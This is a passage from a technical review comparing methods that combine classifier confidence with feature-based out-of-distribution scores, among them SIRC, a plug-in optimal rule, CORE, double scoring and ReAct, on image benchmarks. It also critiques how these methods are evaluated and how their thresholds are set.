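### How SIRC did on photographs

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC with the 200-class ImageNet classifiers and nine unfamiliar collections described earlier. The table gives averages for ResNet-50. The two "accepted" columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions on familiar images. The AUROC measures how well the score separates correct predictions on familiar images from predictions on unfamiliar images.

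| Score | Familiar errors accepted | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 91.0 |
| SIRC, MSP and size | 52.7% | 40.3% | 91.5 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% | 92.6 |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% | 91.8 |
| SIRC, entropy and size | 54.3% | 35.9% | 92.2 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% | 93.4 |

On all three network designs, SIRC's AUROC for familiar errors was less than 0.2 points below that of the original confidence score. The residual was the more useful addition on ResNet-50, even though it was a poor detector by itself.

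The average gain makes SIRC look somewhat better than it is. SIRC with MSP and the residual gains 1.6 points on average, but well over half of that comes from the collection of random noise. Without the noise, the gain is about 0.6 points, most of it from textures and from ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. SIRC made almost no difference on closely related ImageNet classes, which are probably a more realistic challenge than noise.

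SIRC's main strength is that a bad feature score does little harm. On colonoscopy frames, the residual was worse than guessing. Adding it to energy, as ViM does, raised the share of frames wrongly accepted from 14% to 45%. Combining it with entropy through SIRC raised that share only from 17.6% to 18.1%.

Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of unfamiliar images and the relative penalty for accepting them. MSP was best when errors on familiar images made up most of the total penalty. As unfamiliar images became more common or their penalty rose, the version of SIRC with entropy and the residual improved on MSP most consistently.

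### Following the optimal rule more closely

Narasimhan and colleagues tried putting existing scores straight into the optimal rule. Their "plug-in" method uses MSP for the probability of being right and treats a feature score $s_{\text{feat}}$ as an estimate of $P_{\text{in}}(x)/P_{\text{out}}(x)$. It rejects an input if

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\text{MSP}(x)-\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{feat}}(x)} < 1-2c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$$

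This is the optimal rule rearranged, so the method would be optimal if both estimates were perfect.

The comparison used an ImageNet classifier and eight unfamiliar datasets, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. Accepting an unfamiliar image carried three times the penalty of accepting a wrong prediction on a familiar one. The results are the penalty per accepted input, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better. With the residual as the feature score, the plug-in method beat MSP on five datasets and lost on three. SIRC with the residual beat MSP on seven, two of them by tiny margins.

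Averaged over the eight datasets, the cost was 0.233 for MSP, 0.209 for SIRC and 0.208 for the plug-in method. The plug-in method did better than the others where the residual was informative, such as on pictures of celebrities' faces (0.145, against 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for MSP), but worse where the residual was misleading, such as on ImageNet-O (0.378, against about 0.33 for the others). Its better theoretical form gave it almost no average advantage over SIRC, presumably because the residual is a crude estimate of the density ratio.

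When the plug-in method used the size of the feature vector instead, it did worse than MSP on all eight datasets. But with a CIFAR-100 classifier, the same combination beat MSP on every dataset tested.

**Learning from unlabelled inputs.** A deployed system collects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which is useful even without labels. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish known familiar images from such a mixture, then corrected its output for the familiar images in the mixture. The corrected output directly estimates the density ratio. Franc and colleagues proved that familiar data alone are not enough, and in response they propose a similar method, POSCOD, in *SCOD*.

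The approach works best if future unfamiliar inputs resemble those in the mixture. When Narasimhan and colleagues drew both sets of unfamiliar inputs from the same dataset, their learned version had the lowest loss of all the methods on five of seven datasets, although only 10% of the mixture was unfamiliar. When the mixture contained a different kind of unfamiliar image, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, even though 90% of the mixture was unfamiliar. The approach is a sensible option for a recurring problem, such as a clinic regularly receiving the wrong type of scan, but it offers less protection against a new one.

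### Separating the two signals inside the feature vector

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, start from the observation that a full feature vector contains both the evidence for the predicted class and other information about the input. They split the vector $h$ into a part that points along the predicted class's weights $w_{\hat y}$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$h_{\parallel}=\frac{h\cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y}\rVert^2}\,w_{\hat y} \qquad h_{\perp}=h-h_{\parallel}$$

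The remainder has no effect on the predicted class's logit. Yang and colleagues found that the remainders of familiar images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction, while those of unfamiliar images assigned to that class match this direction less well. CORE measures the match with the cosine of the angle between $h_{\perp}$ and the average direction $m_{\hat y}$ for the predicted class:

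$$s(x)=\frac{E(x)-\mu_E}{\sigma_E}+\frac{\cos(h_{\perp},m_{\hat y})-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

$E$ is the energy score, and the means and standard deviations come from familiar training images. About 13 images per class were enough to estimate the directions on ImageNet.

Across five combinations of network and familiar dataset, AUROC-OOD averaged 80.6% for energy alone, 81.3% for the cosine alone and 84.9% for the sum. CORE had the highest average of the 17 methods compared and was best on all three ImageNet networks. A method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances did better on the two CIFAR-100 networks, but its performance dropped sharply on ImageNet. CORE was weaker when the new classes closely resembled the familiar ones. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, it scored 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for energy alone.

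Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the weak correlation between the two parts of the score, which was 0.30 and 0.40 in the two cases they examined. The geometry doesn't guarantee a weak correlation, because the remainder is at right angles only to the weights of the predicted class. It can still affect the logits of every other class, and energy depends on all the logits.

CORE's main results concern OOD detection, so they don't show whether it ranks errors well. Two things suggest it would do worse than MSP. Energy ranked familiar errors about 8 points worse than MSP in the tests by Xia and Bouganis, and CORE adds a second score to energy with equal weight, which is the kind of sum they warned against. But the cosine compares the input with typical members of the *predicted* class. If a bear that the classifier has labelled "ape" has a remainder typical of bears, as it might, the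 cosine would help to expose the error. Replacing energy with MSP and measuring AUROC-f would be an easy way to find out.

### Double scoring

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues define performance measures specifically for the two-gate design. They count a prediction as good only if it is correct and the input is familiar, so accepting any unfamiliar input is an error.

DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted predictions that are good, and recall, the number of good accepted predictions divided by the number of familiar inputs. DS-AURC similarly extends AURC to pairs of thresholds. Many pairs accept the same share of familiar inputs, so DS-AURC takes the pair with the lowest selective risk at each share and averages those risks.

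They paired MSP with several other scores on a CIFAR-100 classifier. The near out-of-distribution images came from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones were handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives AURC for each score alone and DS-AURC for each pair, both multiplied by 1,000.

| Score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
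| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 339.5 | 464.7 | 201.8 | 355.1 |
| Gram matrices | 536.1 | 548.6 | 201.1 | 313.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 220.8 | 347.1 | 197.3 | 334.7 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 198.4 | 321.1 |

Adding Mahalanobis to MSP lowered the average risk (the average error rate among accepted predictions) by less than 0.5% in relative terms on near images and by 3.5% on far ones. Adding Gram matrices instead lowered it by 15% on far images, from about 37% to 31%.

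Gram matrices gave the best pair on far images, even though they ranked inputs much worse than the other feature scores when used alone. A feature gate is useful if it identifies a group of inputs that are almost certainly unfamiliar and that MSP would have accepted. It doesn't have to rank all inputs well, because MSP can rank the rest.

The best feature score to add depended on the network. On DeiT-B, an ImageNet transformer, adding Mahalanobis lowered the risk by 6% on near images and 21% on far ones, while adding Gram matrices barely helped. The same experiments tested SIRC as a single score. SIRC with MSP and the residual did better than MSP alone on CIFAR-100 (198.9 near and 354.7 far) but slightly worse on DeiT-B, so its small but consistent gains on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

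These measures favour pairs of scores over single scores by construction. They choose the best thresholds using the labels of the test images, and a pair can always match a single score by letting one gate accept everything, so DS-AURC can't be worse than AURC. In the first row of the table, pairing MSP with itself appears to lower the risk from 368.1 to 367.6, although a second MSP gate adds no information. The 0.8 gain from Mahalanobis on near images is not much larger than this 0.5 artefact.

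Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) similarly allowed a different weight for each goal when they combined MSP with the nearest-neighbour score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the combination had the same AUROC-OOD as the nearest-neighbour score and the same score as MSP for accuracy on accepted familiar images. A combined score with one fixed weight might not match both.

In a more demanding comparison, every method had to accept at least 80% of CIFAR-10 images and at most 21% of CIFAR-100 images. Franc and colleagues report error rates on the accepted CIFAR-10 images of 0.676% for MSP, 0.665% for nearest neighbours and 0.652% for the two combined. The combination therefore made about two fewer errors than MSP alone per 8,000 accepted predictions. Combining ViM with MSP did no better than MSP alone.

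### Choosing thresholds before the test

A designer has to set thresholds without seeing the labels of future inputs. Li and colleagues simulated this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* by choosing thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10, then applying them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. They paired MSP with ReAct, which caps unusually large features. F1 ranges from 0 to 100.

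| Method | F1 with thresholds set beforehand | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still did best with thresholds set beforehand, although the definition of F1 no longer guarantees this. But choosing suitable thresholds mattered more here than adding a second score, since the pair beat ReAct by only 1.1 points and scored 5.9 points lower than it would have with the best thresholds for the test. The MSP threshold set beforehand was 0.927, while the best value for the test was 0.371.

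This is also just one test, and ReAct works through the output layer, so the result supports the general idea of using two gates but doesn't show that a distance-based gate would work equally well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds chosen on held-out data may fail under a shift, and suggest setting them with artificial shifted data from generative models.

Firmer guarantees are available for familiar data. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method sets a threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit with high probability, and *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to several scores, including one that adds a simple feature distance to confidence. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar inputs that the feature gate is meant to handle.

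In the filtering experiment on skin and breast images, two gates may have looked more accurate only because they rejected more images. A designer can avoid this problem by loosening both thresholds. When Li and colleagues tuned the two thresholds together, the MSP threshold fell from 0.952 to 0.927 and the ReAct threshold from 0.399 to 0.345.

DS-AURC compares methods that accept the same share of familiar inputs. Some of the gain remains in this fairer comparison, especially on far out-of-distribution images, but the measured gain is an upper bound because the thresholds are chosen optimistically.

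### The case against hybrids

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that combining features with confidence does not repair OOD detection. They added normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores and tested the sum on several ImageNet networks. The sum helped some networks detect textures as OOD, but it did not clearly beat the better of the two scores on the iNaturalist species photographs or a difficult collection of new classes. ViM, another method that combines features with confidence, did not consistently beat the two scores either. No combination could have separated dogs from cats in the paper's earlier example, because the network gave both nearly the same features.

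Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a combined gate meant to reject both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Such a gate doesn't need to tell the two apart, as Xia and Bouganis argue, so it can be worth using even if it is never a good OOD detector. Li and colleagues also tested a plain sum, which did worse than two gates in the 512-feature example.

However, the dog that the network confidently labels "cat" is both an undetected unfamiliar input and a bad prediction. Changing the goal doesn't supply the information needed to catch it, which may be why double scoring gained so little on near images with CIFAR-100. Better features would help in such cases, but a better formula wouldn't.

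The tests of SIRC, the plug-in method and double scoring counted every accepted unfamiliar input as a mistake, so they offer little evidence about covariate shift, where the classifier can still be right. A feature gate tuned on new classes could reject many correct predictions on images from a hospital's new scanner, and an MSP gate placed after it could not bring them back. If a designer expects mostly covariate shift, it may be better to use the feature score to flag unusual scans for labelling while the system still gives its predictions, at least until the labels show how accurate those predictions are.
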